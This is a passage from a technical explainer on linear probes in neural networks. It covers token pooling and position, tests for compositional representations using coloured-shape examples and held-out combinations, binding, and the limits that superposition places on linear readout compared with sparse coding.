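The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. But each pooling rule had its own probe, refitted to activations pooled by that rule, so the difference could come from the direction the probe learned or from the tokens it scored. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which an answer's label was based, so it's unclear how well even a good probe should do on that sentence. The result applies to one model and one sentence, and doesn't show which part of the format caused the change.

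### Labelling individual tokens

One can give each token its own label instead of pooling. *Try training token-level probes* used Claude to mark the words that make an answer false. In "The capital of France is London", only "London" was a positive example. The other tokens were negatives, as was every token of the true answers. These are hard negatives because they come from the same kind of answer as the positives.

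On held-out answers, the probe usually gave high scores to the false words and low scores to everything else. It also classified whole answers better than a probe trained on averages, even though it had only 114 labelled answers and the other probe had more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so luck may explain some of the gap. The regularisation strength was also chosen using the test data, and the probe worked only partly on sentences in another format.

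A high AUROC across tokens can be misleading here. Suppose we have a true answer and a false answer, each ten tokens long. The only positive is "London", in the false answer, and the 19 negatives include "Paris", in the true one. A probe that only detects the name completing the answer scores both cities equally and the other 18 tokens lower. Its AUROC is 18.5/19, or about 0.97, although it can't tell true answers from false ones. Comparing only the two city names would reveal this, because the AUROC would then be 0.5. The probe in the write-up seems to have learned more than this, since it mostly left the true answers unmarked.

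It can also be difficult to say which token makes a statement false. In "The human heart has two chambers", the wrong word is "two", but the model can't represent the error until it reads "chambers", because the sentence could still have turned out to be true.

### When position makes little difference

Gilg and colleagues compared probes at three positions between the user's message and the model's reply: the marker that ends the message, the token that names the assistant's role, and the newline before the reply. In Gemma, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences differed by less than 0.01 across positions. In Qwen, probes at the two later positions did slightly better. From the middle layers onwards, probes trained at different positions had similar directions.

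This agreement makes sense because all three positions come after the whole task, so nothing new about the task appears between them. It doesn't conflict with the evidence that position matters elsewhere.

Similar probe accuracy at different token positions can also be a warning sign. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B and let the model continue. They then trained probes to predict whether it would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. The probes used activations from before, at and after the edit, and accuracy varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across these positions.

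An activation from before the edit can't contain any information about the error. If the probes rely little on the other positions, they may be predicting mainly from question difficulty, which affected the model's behaviour far more than the type of error did. Steering along a single probe direction also failed to change which of the three behaviours the model showed, at any layer or strength tested.

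The choice of token position should matter most when a property depends on a few words, when texts in the two classes end with different tokens, or when a probe trained at one position is used at others. It should matter least among positions that come after all the relevant text and have similar tokens in both classes.

### Checking for position effects

A simple check is to score every token, including those in clean texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) displays such scores as heat maps. If a probe for false statements gives high scores to the tokens before "London" in "The capital of France is London", it must be responding to something other than falsehood.

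Another check is to test the probe at a position where it wasn't trained, then train a new probe there and compare the two on held-out texts:

| Original probe at the new position | New probe at the new position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | one direction works at both positions |
| fails | works | the information is there, but the original direction doesn't recover it |
| fails | fails | a linear probe can't read the property there |

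Only the second row shows that the probe failed because of its direction. In that case, training on both positions together is worth trying, since a single direction may work at both.

Neither check shows which positions the model uses. To find out, one can swap activations at each position in turn, and then at several together in case the model stores the property at more than one. If a swap has no effect at a position where the probe works well, later layers may take the property from another token.

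## Can a probe show that a model builds its representations from separate parts?

A probe can provide evidence that a model builds its representations from separate parts if researchers test it on combinations of properties that were absent from the probe's training data. A model that processes a red star might represent "red" and "star" separately and combine them, or it might represent red stars in a way that has nothing in common with how it represents red circles. A probe for "red" that is tested only on combinations it was trained on can succeed in both cases.

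### Three codes for coloured shapes

Thorpe (1989) used coloured shapes to illustrate how groups of neurons might represent objects. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) returned to these examples and considered what a linear probe could read from each. Suppose there are 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), and each neuron is either on (1) or off (0).

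The one-per-object code has 16 neurons, one for each combination, so a red star turns on only the red-star neuron. The compositional code has eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red star turns on "red" and "star". The binary code has four neurons and gives each object a number from 0 to 15 in binary digits, so a red star might be 1011.

A linear probe can detect "red" perfectly in either code, by giving a weight of 1 to each of the four neurons for red objects in the one-per-object code, or to the red neuron in the compositional code. But as Olah points out, it doesn't seem right to say that the one-per-object code has a "red" feature. The probe creates the category by adding up four unrelated neurons.

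The same probe usually fails on the binary code. Each way of dividing the 16 objects into positives and negatives is a yes-or-no function of four binary digits, and there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 such functions. A linear probe can compute only 1,882 of them, about 3%, according to *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. If we assign the 16 numbers at random, the chance that a linear probe can separate the four red objects from the rest is 88 in 1,820, about 5%.

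Some assignments are much better for a linear probe. If the first two digits give the colour and the last two give the shape, with 10 for red, then the first digit minus the second is 1 for red objects and at most 0 for all others, so a direction represents red even though no single neuron does.

| Code | Neurons | Groupings that a linear probe can separate |
|---|---|---|
| One-per-object | 16 | 65,536 |
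| Compositional | 8 | 6,902 |
| Binary | 4 | 1,882 |

With the one-per-object code, a probe can produce any grouping because it has a separate weight for each object. With the compositional code, some groupings are impossible. For example, no probe can accept red circles and blue stars but reject red stars and blue circles. Each pair's scores add up to $w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}} + w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{star}}$, so the first two scores can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. The 6,902 separable groupings are those that contain no such pattern.

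If a probe can pick out an arbitrary grouping, such as red circles and blue stars, as easily as it picks out red objects, its success with "red" is weak evidence that the model represents red as a separate part.

### Leaving out a shape

To distinguish the one-per-object code from the compositional code, we can train the probe for "red" on circles, squares and triangles, then test it on stars. With a mean-difference probe and the constant left out, the scores are as follows:

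| Object | One-per-object code | Compositional code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.33 | 1 |
| Green circle | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Red star (not in training) | 0 | 1 |
| Green star (not in training) | 0 | −0.33 |

In the one-per-object code, the neurons for stars were off in every training example, so the probe gives them zero weight and all stars get the same score. Logistic regression has the same problem, because training changes each weight in proportion to its neuron's activation, and the weight of a neuron that is always off never changes. In the compositional code, red stars turn on the same red neuron as red circles, so the probe transfers perfectly to stars.

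If we trained the probe on some pictures of all 16 objects and tested it on other pictures of the same objects, it would be perfectly accurate on both codes, so this test wouldn't distinguish them.

We also need to leave out stars of every colour. If we leave out only red stars, a red star still scores 0 in the one-per-object code, but the 12 non-red objects, which now include green stars, each score −0.08. The red star ranks above all of them, so the AUROC is 1 even though the probe has learned nothing about red stars.

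The training data must also vary shape independently of colour. If all the red examples were circles and all the green ones squares, a probe on the compositional code would give as much weight to shape as to colour, so it would fail on red squares. A probe for French recipes can confuse language with topic for the same reason. Failure on new combinations is evidence against separate parts only if the probe could have learned to distinguish those parts from the training data it was given.

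### Steering the same codes

The two codes also respond differently to steering. In the one-per-object code, adding the "red" probe's direction to the activation for a green star turns on the neurons for red circles, red squares, red triangles and red stars, while the green-star neuron stays on. In the compositional code, it turns on the red neuron and leaves the shape neurons unchanged, though the green neuron also stays on.

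We can turn green down by adding the average activation of red objects minus that of green objects:

| Code | Activation of a green star after the push |
|---|---|
| One-per-object | green star 0.75, other green objects −0.25 each, every red object 0.25 |
| Compositional | red 1, star 1, all others 0 |

In the compositional code, the activation is now exactly that of a red star. In the one-per-object code, the red-star neuron is no more active than the red-circle neuron, and some neurons have values that no real object produces.

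Separate probes for colour and shape wouldn't detect the problem. In the one-per-object code, the four red neurons add up to 1 and the four green ones to 0, while the star neurons add up to 1 and those for each other shape to 0. The probes would therefore give the same outputs as for a real red star. To detect the problem, we need an output that depends on the combination of colour and shape. In a model that recognises road signs, for example, we could change green to red in the representation of a green octagon and check whether the model now classifies it as a stop sign.

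### Cross-condition generalisation

Leaving out a shape is an example of a more general test, which trains a linear classifier on some conditions and measures its accuracy on the rest. For the coloured shapes, a condition is one combination of colour and shape. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) calls this accuracy, averaged over different choices of which conditions to leave out, cross-condition generalisation performance.

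Two monkeys learned to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. The correct responses and the rewards depended on which of two contexts the monkeys were in, and the context changed without any signal. The four images and two contexts made eight conditions. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, and trained linear classifiers on their firing rates.

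Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and classifiers could decode nearly all of these divisions in every area, including ones with no meaning in the task. Context was one of the meaningful divisions. Classifiers trained on all the conditions decoded it with about 90% accuracy both in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just after an image appeared and in the anterior cingulate cortex shortly before the image appeared. On conditions left out of training, accuracy at those times was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but about 80% in the anterior cingulate cortex.

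Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network to read handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A linear probe on the network's last hidden layer, which had 100 neurons, could decode all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly. But only the two divisions that the network had learned to report generalised to left-out digits better than chance. The researchers knew which two properties the network needed, so this is strong evidence that the test can identify structure that ordinary probing misses.

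The evidence that this structure matters for the monkeys' behaviour is weaker. Cross-condition accuracy for context was lower before mistakes than before correct responses, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because the ordinary drops were not significant. In the prefrontal areas, the ordinary drops are almost as large as the cross-condition ones, and they are not significant mainly because their uncertainty is about three times as large.

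A related measure, the parallelism score, requires no test on left-out conditions. It compares the direction from green to red among circles with the direction from green to red among stars:

$$\cos\big(h_{\text{red circle}} - h_{\text{green circle}},\; h_{\text{red star}} - h_{\text{green star}}\big)$$

In the compositional code, both differences turn the red neuron on and the green one off, so the cosine is 1. In the one-per-object code, the differences involve four separate neurons, so the cosine is 0.

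The truth probes that fail on negated statements fail the same kind of test, with negation in place of shape. These probes failed in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B but not in the middle ones, so a model could represent truth as a separate part in one layer but not in another.

Passing the test for one property doesn't show that the whole representation consists of separate parts. If all red objects had one activation and all other objects had another, a probe for "red" would transfer perfectly to new shapes, but only because the activations carried no information about shape. We should test both colour and shape. Even if both pass, the model may also have features for particular combinations. Bernardi and colleagues found this in the monkeys. Classifiers for context and reward generalised to left-out conditions, but classifiers could also decode many more divisions of the conditions than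 a purely compositional code would allow.

### Does generalisation require separate parts?

The coloured shapes show that a compositional code allows a probe to generalise to new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result in the opposite direction. They consider $k$ properties with two values each, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with the logistic loss. Suppose that every allowed training set produces classifiers that are right about all $2^k$ combinations, and that switching to another allowed training set doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Then the activation for a combination $c$ must be a sum with one vector for each property:

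$$z_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}$$

The direction in which one property changes must also be perpendicular to the directions in which the others change. The proof covers any training set with one more than half of the combinations, as well as sets made up of one starting combination and the $k$ that differ from it in a single property.

An invented example shows why adding up parts isn't enough. Suppose that changing green to red adds (1, 0) to the activation and changing a circle to a star adds (0.8, 0.6), so the two directions aren't perpendicular:

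| Object | Activation |
|---|---|
| Green circle | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) |
| Green star | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Red star | (1.8, 0.6) |

Suppose we train a probe for "red" on every combination except green stars. Without regularisation, logistic regression approaches the widest-margin direction, which is (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5. The green star scores 0.8, so the probe wrongly classifies it as red. If we leave out red stars instead, the direction is (0.6, −0.8) with a threshold of 0.3. The red star scores 0.6, so the probe classifies it correctly. Whether the probe generalises therefore depends on which combination we leave out. If changing a circle to a star added (0, 1), the probe would be right whichever combination we left out.

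The example also shows that a probe can generalise from one training set even when the directions aren't perpendicular. The theorem applies only if the probe generalises from every allowed training set and gives the same probabilities each time, a requirement that Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. So a probe that succeeds on one held-out shape doesn't show that the representations have the geometry in the theorem.

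Real image models fit this geometry only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images in which properties such as shape, size and position vary independently. They restricted the activations to the directions that linear probes use and rescaled them so that no direction dominated. Sums of vectors, one for each property, then explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% in a baseline with random weights. The directions in which different properties change had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one.

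Models whose activations were closer to such a sum also did better on new combinations when the probes were trained on 10% of all combinations. The theory predicts this correlation, but the models also differ in training data, size and general quality, and some of these differences could improve both the fit and the accuracy. An experiment that changed only the geometry of one model's activations would be more informative.

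### Random features

A linear probe can read any grouping of objects from the one-per-object code because the code has a neuron for every object. Similarly, a probe can read continuous properties from a network with enough random features, even if the network has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses this to argue that a successful probe is weak evidence about how a representation is organised.

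A random feature is a function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the input whose parameters $\omega$ we draw at random and never train, like a neuron in a new network. Many smooth properties $z(x)$, such as an object's position in a picture, can be written as a weighted average over all the features we might have drawn. A network with $d$ random features is a sample from these, and a linear probe can approximate the average by weighting the sample:

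$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

This works like an opinion poll, where a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the population average. The expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $K$ is the largest value a feature can take and $R$ measures how large the weights $\beta$ have to be. A property that changes gradually with the input usually needs small weights, while one that changes abruptly needs large ones or can't be written this way at all. If $K$ is 1 and $R$ is 3, for example, 900 random features are enough for an expected squared error of 0.01.

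The argument explains how a probe can succeed on an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio's did on handwritten digits. Training can still improve a probe's results at the sizes people use. Linear probes on DINOv3-B/16, an image model with 768 numbers per activation, explained 91% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in simple drawings. They explained 66% when the model had random weights, and most of the shortfall was on the small animals.

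### Predicting the activation from the properties

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish a representation that merely contains the properties from one that consists mainly of them. They call the second a linear world model, in which the activation is a linear function of the properties plus a small remainder. They propose three diagnostics.

Reverse predictivity measures the fraction of the activation's variance that one can predict from the properties. This is the reverse $R^2$, as opposed to the forward $R^2$ of an ordinary probe, which predicts the properties from the activation. For the coloured shapes, the forward $R^2$ for colour and shape is 1 in both the one-per-object code and the compositional code. The reverse $R^2$ is also 1 in the compositional code but 0.4 in the one-per-object code, where the remaining 60% of the variance comes from particular combinations of colour and shape.

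Spectral concentration measures how well the properties predict the activations along the directions in which the activations vary most, using as many directions as there are independent properties. The last diagnostic, out-of-distribution generalisation, tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another, such as a different drawing style. This is similar to the test with left-out shapes.

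Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics in a simulation with two known numerical properties. They converted these into 256 random cosine features, which they fed to networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the two properties. They trained some of the latter with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
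|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The ordinary probe can't distinguish the three networks, but reverse predictivity can. The properties explain about 25% of the variance in the cosine features, so most of the random network's score of 0.2 may come from its input. The effect of weight decay makes sense because reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes. The other diagnostics separated the networks less clearly at this width. For instance, the random network's spectral concentration was as high as 0.71.

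A high score on these diagnostics doesn't establish that a model has a linear world model of the chosen properties, though a low score rules one out. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the trained DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.09, while the same network with random weights had 0.61. The trained network still had the better forward $R^2$ (0.42 against 0.16). On another set of simple images, even the raw pixels had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84. When a picture contains a single object, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, so an untrained network can score well just because its representations resemble its input.

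On the drawings of people and animals, the trained model did score higher than the random one, but its reverse $R^2$ was only about 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues compare such numbers with a ceiling, because a linear function of 12 properties can explain no more variance than the 12 directions along which the activations vary most. DINOv3-B/16 reached 35% of this ceiling in one of the two drawing styles, compared with 5% for random weights. In larger models of the same family, the forward $R^2$ was higher but the reverse $R^2$ was lower, probably because a larger model has more room to represent other things.

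A low reverse $R^2$ is therefore evidence against a compositional code only if the list of properties is nearly complete. Suppose a model stores 100 independent properties along 100 perpendicular directions with equal variance. The code is perfectly compositional, but each property explains only 1% of the variance. The ceiling is also 1%, so dividing by it gives a corrected score of 100%. But if one of the other properties had ten times the variance, the ceiling would be ten times the probed property's share, and the corrected score would be only 10%. Language models represent so many properties that a probe for sentiment would almost certainly have a low reverse $R^2$, however the model organises them. Testing the probe on new combinations seems more useful for these models, because it doesn't require a list of everything else they represent.

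### Which colour belongs to which shape?

Suppose a picture contains a red circle and a blue square. In the compositional code, it turns on the neurons for red, blue, circle and square. A picture of a blue circle and a red square turns on the same four neurons. Probes for the four properties give correct answers for both pictures, but no probe of any kind can tell the pictures apart, because their activations are identical. In the one-per-object code, a probe can tell them apart, because each picture turns on a different pair of neurons.

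This is the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a duck perched on a capybara, which would have the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck if the model simply added a vector for each animal. They survey ways in which a network could avoid this. One is to transform the two objects' vectors $x$ and $y$ with different matrices before adding them:

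$$r = Ax + By$$

If $x$ is the object on the left and $y$ is the one on the right, red now has two directions, $A v_{\text{red}}$ for a red object on the left and $B v_{\text{red}}$ for one on the right. If $A$ and $B$ are random matrices and the space has many dimensions, these directions are nearly perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

Echo features complicate the test with held-out conditions. A probe for "red" trained only on objects on the left would perform near chance on objects on the right, although the model builds both from the same parts. It would be fairer to use only objects on the left, training on some shapes and testing on the others. A probe trained on both sides would find roughly $A v_{\text{red}} + B v_{\text{red}}$ and would detect red anywhere in the picture, but steering with it would make both objects redder.

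Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echo features might be one reason the best direction for prediction differs from the best one for control. Attention applies matrices to the information it copies between tokens, so an activation could contain one toxicity direction for the current word and another, an echo, for the previous word. If a researcher trained a probe only on harmless words at the ends of toxic prompts, it might find just the echo, while the model's next word might depend more on the direction for the current word. Their example is hypothetical and would need testing in a real model.

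In text, a model can also keep objects apart by storing them at different token positions. In "a red circle and a blue square", attention can copy "red" to the token "circle" and "blue" to the token "square", and a probe at either token could then read that object's colour. A model might instead give "red" and "circle" a matching tag that has no meaning by itself. A probe that reads one token at a time could then miss the connection, which appears only when the two activations are compared.

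A test for binding should use positives and negatives that contain the same parts in different pairings. A probe for "there is a red circle" might do very well just by detecting red if most of the negatives contain nothing red. But if every positive contains a red circle and a blue square, and every negative contains a blue circle and a red square, a probe that detects only the separate parts has an AUROC of 0.5.

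Kutluozen and colleagues tried a version of this with drawings of faces. When a picture contained one face, linear probes on DINOv3-B/16 predicted the position and size of its parts with correlations of at least 0.98. When it contained two faces, the probes explained less than about 45% of the variance in any property of either face. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't reliably bind properties to faces under a single linear readout. However, the probes had to predict the properties of the left and right faces separately, and the faces could be anywhere in the picture. Identifying the left face requires comparing two positions, which a linear probe can't do, so the information may be present in another form.

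### Features with more than one dimension

A linear probe reads one number from an activation, but some properties don't lie along a line. Hue is an example, because the colours run from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. If we number hues from 0 to 1, the two ends are the same colour. A model could store a hue $t$ as a point on a circle:

$$h = (\cos 2\pi t,\; \sin 2\pi t)$$

Suppose a model stores hue $t$, which runs from 0 to 1 around the color wheel, as $h = (\cos 2\pi t, \sin 2\pi t)$. This stores hue perfectly, but a linear probe trained to predict $t$ explains only 61% of its variance if all hues are equally common, because no linear function of $h$ can jump from 1 back to 0. Two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, together recover the hue exactly. Kutluozen and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the drawings of faces, where the predicted hue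 bent away from the true one at both ends of the scale. Their diagnostics can also give a low score to a property that the model stores faithfully along a curve.

Steering is also harder on a circle. Adding a multiple of one direction moves the activation in a straight line, so it leaves the circle. For example, adding (1, 0) to the hue at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41% further from the centre than any real hue. To change one hue into another without leaving the circle, we would have to rotate the activation, which requires knowing both dimensions.

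A property with several values may also need more than one dimension. In the compositional code, the four colours span three dimensions, and a probe for "red" finds only one of them. Erasing that direction makes red harder to recognise but leaves green, blue and yellow as distinct as before. In the image models that Uselis and colleagues studied, the vectors for properties with ordered values, such as position or size, mostly varied along one to four dimensions, while those for unordered properties varied along more. If language models are similar, this may be one reason erasing a single probed direction often has little effect on their behaviour.

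## Why can a feature be stored linearly and still escape a linear probe?

A model can store a feature as a direction in its activations without any linear probe being able to read it reliably. A probe's dot product with the activations also picks up other features. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, no set of probes can avoid this interference completely.

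Let $y$ be the activation, $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $a_i$ the direction that stores it. With $m$ features, linear storage means that

$$y = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m = Wz$$

where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the storage directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish this from linear accessibility, which requires a probe direction $b_i$ for each feature such that $z_i \approx b_i \cdot y$. Substituting the sum for $y$ gives

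$$b_i \cdot y = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

A perfect probe for feature $i$ has $b_i \cdot a_i = 1$ and $b_i \cdot a_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$. Any nonzero $b_i \cdot a_j$ is interference, because feature $j$ then changes the reading of feature $i$.

Linear probes can read every feature exactly if no storage direction is a weighted sum of the others, even when the directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. As in the earlier discussion of filters and patterns, the direction that reads a feature differs from the direction that adds it. The condition fails when there are more features than dimensions, because some storage directions must then be weighted sums of others.

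### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model stores three features in a plane, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (1,\, 0) \qquad a_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87) \qquad a_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. If we read feature 1 along its own storage direction, we therefore get

$$a_1 \cdot y = z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_3$$

Every other active feature lowers the reading by half that feature's strength. When all three features have strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no method can recover the features from it.

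But suppose that at most two features are active at once and that strengths are never negative. Then the three scores $s_i = a_i \cdot y$ are enough to recover every feature exactly:

$$z_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(s_i - \min(s_1, s_2, s_3)\big)$$

The smallest score belongs to an inactive feature and equals minus half the total strength of the active ones, so we can use it to calculate how much interference to correct for. Taking a minimum is not linear, and no linear probe can replace it. Suppose we want to detect whether feature 1 is above 0.5. Strengths of (0.6, 1, 0) give the activation (0.1, 0.87), and strengths of (0.6, 0, 1) give (0.1, −0.87). A correct probe must score both above its threshold. Their midpoint is (0.1, 0), which is the activation for feature 1 alone at 0.1. A linear probe's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so it is also above the threshold,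 and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as above 0.5.

### Perfect in training, wrong on a new combination

A probe can still look perfect if its training data lack one combination of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

With the three directions above, the probe $b = (1, 0.58)$ is perfect on the training data. It's perpendicular to $a_2$, so it ignores feature 2, and its output is $z_1 - z_3$. In training, feature 3 appears only when feature 1 is absent, so subtracting $z_3$ never lowers the score of an example that contains feature 1.

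| Strengths | In training? | Score along $a_1$ | Score along $b$ | Nonlinear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1, 0) | yes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 1) | yes | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | no | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy falls from 100% on the training combinations to 62.5% on the new one. All the errors are misses, and the probe detects only a quarter of the cases where feature 1 is above 0.5. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version, where the first direction is twice as long as the others, accuracy at the same angles is 75%.

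The storage direction $a_1$ would have been a better choice. With a threshold of 0.25, it is only about 94% accurate on equal numbers of the two training combinations, but 87.5% accurate on the new one. Training removed the interference from feature 2 by doubling the interference from feature 3.

In the previous section, a probe's failure on a held-out combination was evidence that the activation was not a sum of separate parts, provided the training data had varied the parts independently. Here the activation is such a sum, but the probe still fails because three directions can't fit into two dimensions without interfering with each other.

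Steering doesn't require linear accessibility. Adding $a_1$ to the activation raises $z_1$ by 1 in the equation for storage, whether or not a probe can read feature 1. However, if features 2 and 3 are both active at strength 1, adding $a_1$ gives (0, 0), which later layers can't distinguish from an activation with no active features.

### How many dimensions does a linear probe need?

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions $d$ a model needs to store $m$ features if at most $k$ of them are active in any one text. If a nonlinear method may recover the strengths, a classical result from a field called compressed sensing says that

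$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough. The $O$ means "at most a constant times", and the result doesn't depend on the size of that constant. If linear probes have to recover every feature to within an error of $\varepsilon$, then

$$d = O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2 \log m\right) \text{ is enough, and } d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \text{ is necessary.}$$

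The $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times", and the subscript means that the constant depends on $\varepsilon$. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of active features for linear probes, but only in proportion to the number of active features for nonlinear recovery. In both cases, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so requiring features to be linearly accessible limits superposition but doesn't rule it out.

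The square comes from the worst case, in which the interference from every active feature has the same sign. To keep the total below $\varepsilon$, each feature can contribute at most $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have dot products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so getting them below $\varepsilon/k$ takes about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. The factor $\log m$ is needed to keep even the largest dot product between any two features below that limit.

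Choosing the directions more cleverly doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues prove that if $d$ is too small, every group of about $m/4k$ features contains two that interfere with each other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $2k$ features must then interfere this much with a single probe, and at least $k$ of them shift its score in the same direction. A text in which those $k$ features are active gives that probe an error larger than $\varepsilon$.

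Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. By their figures, nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They point out that a typical transformer has 4,096, which is enough only for nonlinear recovery.

These numbers come from setting the unknown constants to 1. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear recovery needed a constant of about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The estimate for linear recovery is much less certain. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to prove that $k^2 \log m$ is enough would need over two million dimensions here for an error of 0.5, which is worse than giving every feature its own dimension. Their lower bound for graded features also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is greater than $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which is 2.24 in this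 example. No feature here is ever stronger than 1, so the bound doesn't apply. Their lower bound for features that are either on or off does cover the example, but its constant is also unknown. The example therefore shows how differently the two requirements grow, but not that 4,096 dimensions are too few.

The bounds also assume that every probe must work on every possible combination of features, and the average case is much easier. If storage directions are random and 100 other features are active at strength 1, the interference in a probe's score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so a probe for one feature makes a mistake on only about one text in 1,500. But if we ran a million of these probes on a single text, they would flag about 690 inactive features along with the 100 active ones.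 Linear probes could therefore detect single features very accurately even if they can't recover the model's full set of features. Real features don't have random directions or occur independently, so the true interference could be larger or smaller.

### Solving for the features

Sparse coding is a nonlinear alternative that looks for the few features that best explain a given activation. If we know the storage directions, we can solve

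$$\min_{\hat z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,|y - W\hat z|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\hat z_i|$$

The first term penalises estimates $\hat z$ that don't reproduce the activation, and the second penalises using many or strong features. FISTA, a standard algorithm, starts with every strength at zero, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the error and moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount, so that weak ones drop out. It solves the problem separately for each activation, typically in 100 to 300 steps.

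A sparse autoencoder instead estimates all the strengths in one pass through a small trained network, the encoder. This is much faster, but the encoder can learn to rely on which features occurred together in training.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, 10 of them active at a time. They mixed the features with a random matrix, so they knew the true directions. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only alongside features from the first half of the list, and in the test only alongside features from the second half.

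FISTA with the true directions, called the oracle, was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained the information, and a method given the directions could extract it. The oracle can't be used on a real model because nobody knows the true directions.

When sparse coding also had to learn the directions, it did better than the linear probe with up to 500 features (92% against 83%) but worse with more. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations at any size.

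With 10,000 features, linear regression trained on the true strengths produced estimates whose correlation with those strengths averaged only 0.07. Yet its estimate for feature 1 still detected the label with an AUROC of about 0.93. We'd expect this if a probe can read one feature well without recovering them all. The average is probably low partly because there was too little data, though. With 5,000 training examples and 10 features active in each, a typical feature appeared only about five times.

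### Wrong directions or a poor encoder?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders fail mainly because they learn the wrong directions. They kept each autoencoder's learned directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA, which should have helped a lot if the encoder were the main problem. The correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding that learned its own directions. At 5,000 features, the autoencoders' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones.

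The exception was the Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. With 100 features, its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000, it still activated about the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct.

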